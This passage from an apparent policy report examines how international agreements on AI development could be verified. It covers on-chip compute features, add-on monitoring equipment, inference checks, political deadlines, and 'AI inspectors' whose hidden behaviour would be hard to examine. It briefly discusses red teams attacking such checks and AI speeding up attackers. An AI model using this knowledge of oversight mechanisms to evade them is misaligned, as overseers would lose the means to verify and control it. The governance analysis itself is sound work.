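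Delay makes this worse, because the stock of computing power without the feature also doubles every nine months. By the time the first chips with the feature went on sale, that stock would be four times today's size if development took 18 months, and 40 times if it took four years. The share covered would still reach 95% 39 months after sales began, but after a four-year delay the remaining 5% would be 40 times larger than if sales had begun today. Even a successful on-chip programme would therefore need a register, inspections or add-on equipment for the older chips.

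### The manufacturing window

Ansari argues that hardware mechanisms are easiest to require while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips, because those countries' governments can tell the companies what to build. Ansari expects this leverage to fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and about 2036 in an optimistic one.

The programme would take five and a half to eight years, so if development begins in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The fastest version would barely meet the pessimistic deadline, while the slowest would miss it by more than two years but finish before the optimistic one. Ansari concludes that there is almost no margin for delay.

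The dates are scenarios, not based on a forecast of chip production. Ansari's sources disagree about China's chip industry, and most of their evidence predates 2026. One describes China's chipmaking as generations behind in areas such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography, another says Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third puts independence years if not decades away. These descriptions are partly compatible, since a company may design a competitive chip long before it can manufacture millions. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation, so using the leverage too aggressively could shorten the time that it lasts.

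Manufacturing leverage matters most if the United States and its allies impose the mechanism. If China wanted the treaty, it could require its own companies to add the feature, although the United States would then have to trust chips made in China. A more spread-out industry would also make it harder to count new chips and therefore harder to find every cluster that needs add-on equipment.

Distributed training could also reduce the time available to develop these checks. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He thinks large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if the method keeps improving. Plan A's ten-year window before computing becomes untrackable ends at about the same time as Ansari's optimistic case. Both dates are judgements, so their agreement only weakly supports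 either one.

### Political demand and the pace of AI

According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and in a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. If either is right, chip features that become widespread between 2032 and 2035 will arrive too late to help govern that transition. Add-on equipment might arrive in time, at least for inference.

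Demand for such equipment rose sharply in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the request for tools to pace automated AI development. Their letter acknowledged that the world lacks those tools. IFP has since proposed a public-private consortium to fund prototypes, run the test clusters and build a fully verifiable data centre. The consortium is only a proposal, but it would directly address the shortages of people and hardware.

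Political leaders are proposing shorter deadlines. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact that includes independent checks.

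Both efforts are due to produce something before Lucid's 16-GPU project ends. An agreement reached in 2027 could include disclosure, inspections and a promise to add equipment later, but it couldn't rely on tested workload checks. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, with intelligence agencies doing much of the checking. It warns that without better tools, an attempt to pace AI development could end up pausing it.

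Agreement between the United States and China would matter most. IFP recommends using their bilateral AI dialogue to prepare verification measures alongside guidelines for rapid capability growth. Asia Society expects that divided responsibilities within both governments will make it hard to turn even a politically endorsed dialogue into a lasting process. Small joint experiments on public models would suit this stage.

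Proposed limits have also moved beyond training compute. OpenAI's leaders want limits on capability, and IFP's version of pacing would restrict some kinds of automated AI research above a risk threshold. Cankaya's sample treaty rules include reporting models during and after training, testing them before even internal use, and banning certain applications. A perfect count of operations would not show whether a company had followed any of these rules.

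A verifier would need to know which model was running and what it was doing. If an AI company used a permitted model to design the next one, the meter would record inference, just as it would if a customer asked for help with a spreadsheet. Recomputation in a guarded cluster could confirm which model produced the text and let trusted software examine what the text was for. For rules like these, the inference checks now in pilots may be more useful than a meter built into the chip, although they could miss research split into small pieces that look harmless separately.

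### Whether AI can shorten the schedule

AI could help build the checks. The evidence IFP collects on automated research is strong for software and well-defined experiments. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time (five to seven days) improved it by 23%. IFP also reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months.

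None of that evidence comes from verification hardware, but AI will probably speed up writing firmware, searching code for flaws, analysing power readings and inventing disguises for a red team to try. These tasks make up much of the work on a prototype, and a field with about 15 full-time engineers could gain a lot from doing them faster.

The gain would be smaller for chip features, because faster engineering shortens only the development stage. Even if AI reduced development time to zero, spreading the feature would still take four years, so AI could save at most 18 months of the five-and-a-half-year schedule (27%) and half of the eight-year one. Add-on equipment avoids that four-year wait, but faster engineering would not shorten an 18-month trial to measure false alarms. Testing more machines can produce the same number of readings sooner, but a shorter trial may miss faults that appear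 only as equipment ages or software changes.

IFP also describes "AI inspectors", trusted AI systems that would read confidential records in the other side's facility, report only whether that side had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. They could reduce the amount of custom software engineers have to write. But both states would first have to agree to trust the same AI system, and a large model is even harder to examine for hidden behaviour than a chip.

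Attackers will have AI's help too. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, they would grow about 12-fold over an 18-month red-team project. A system that survived attacks in the first month might not survive them in the last, so the testers would have to repeat the early attacks with newer models before the result could support a treaty.
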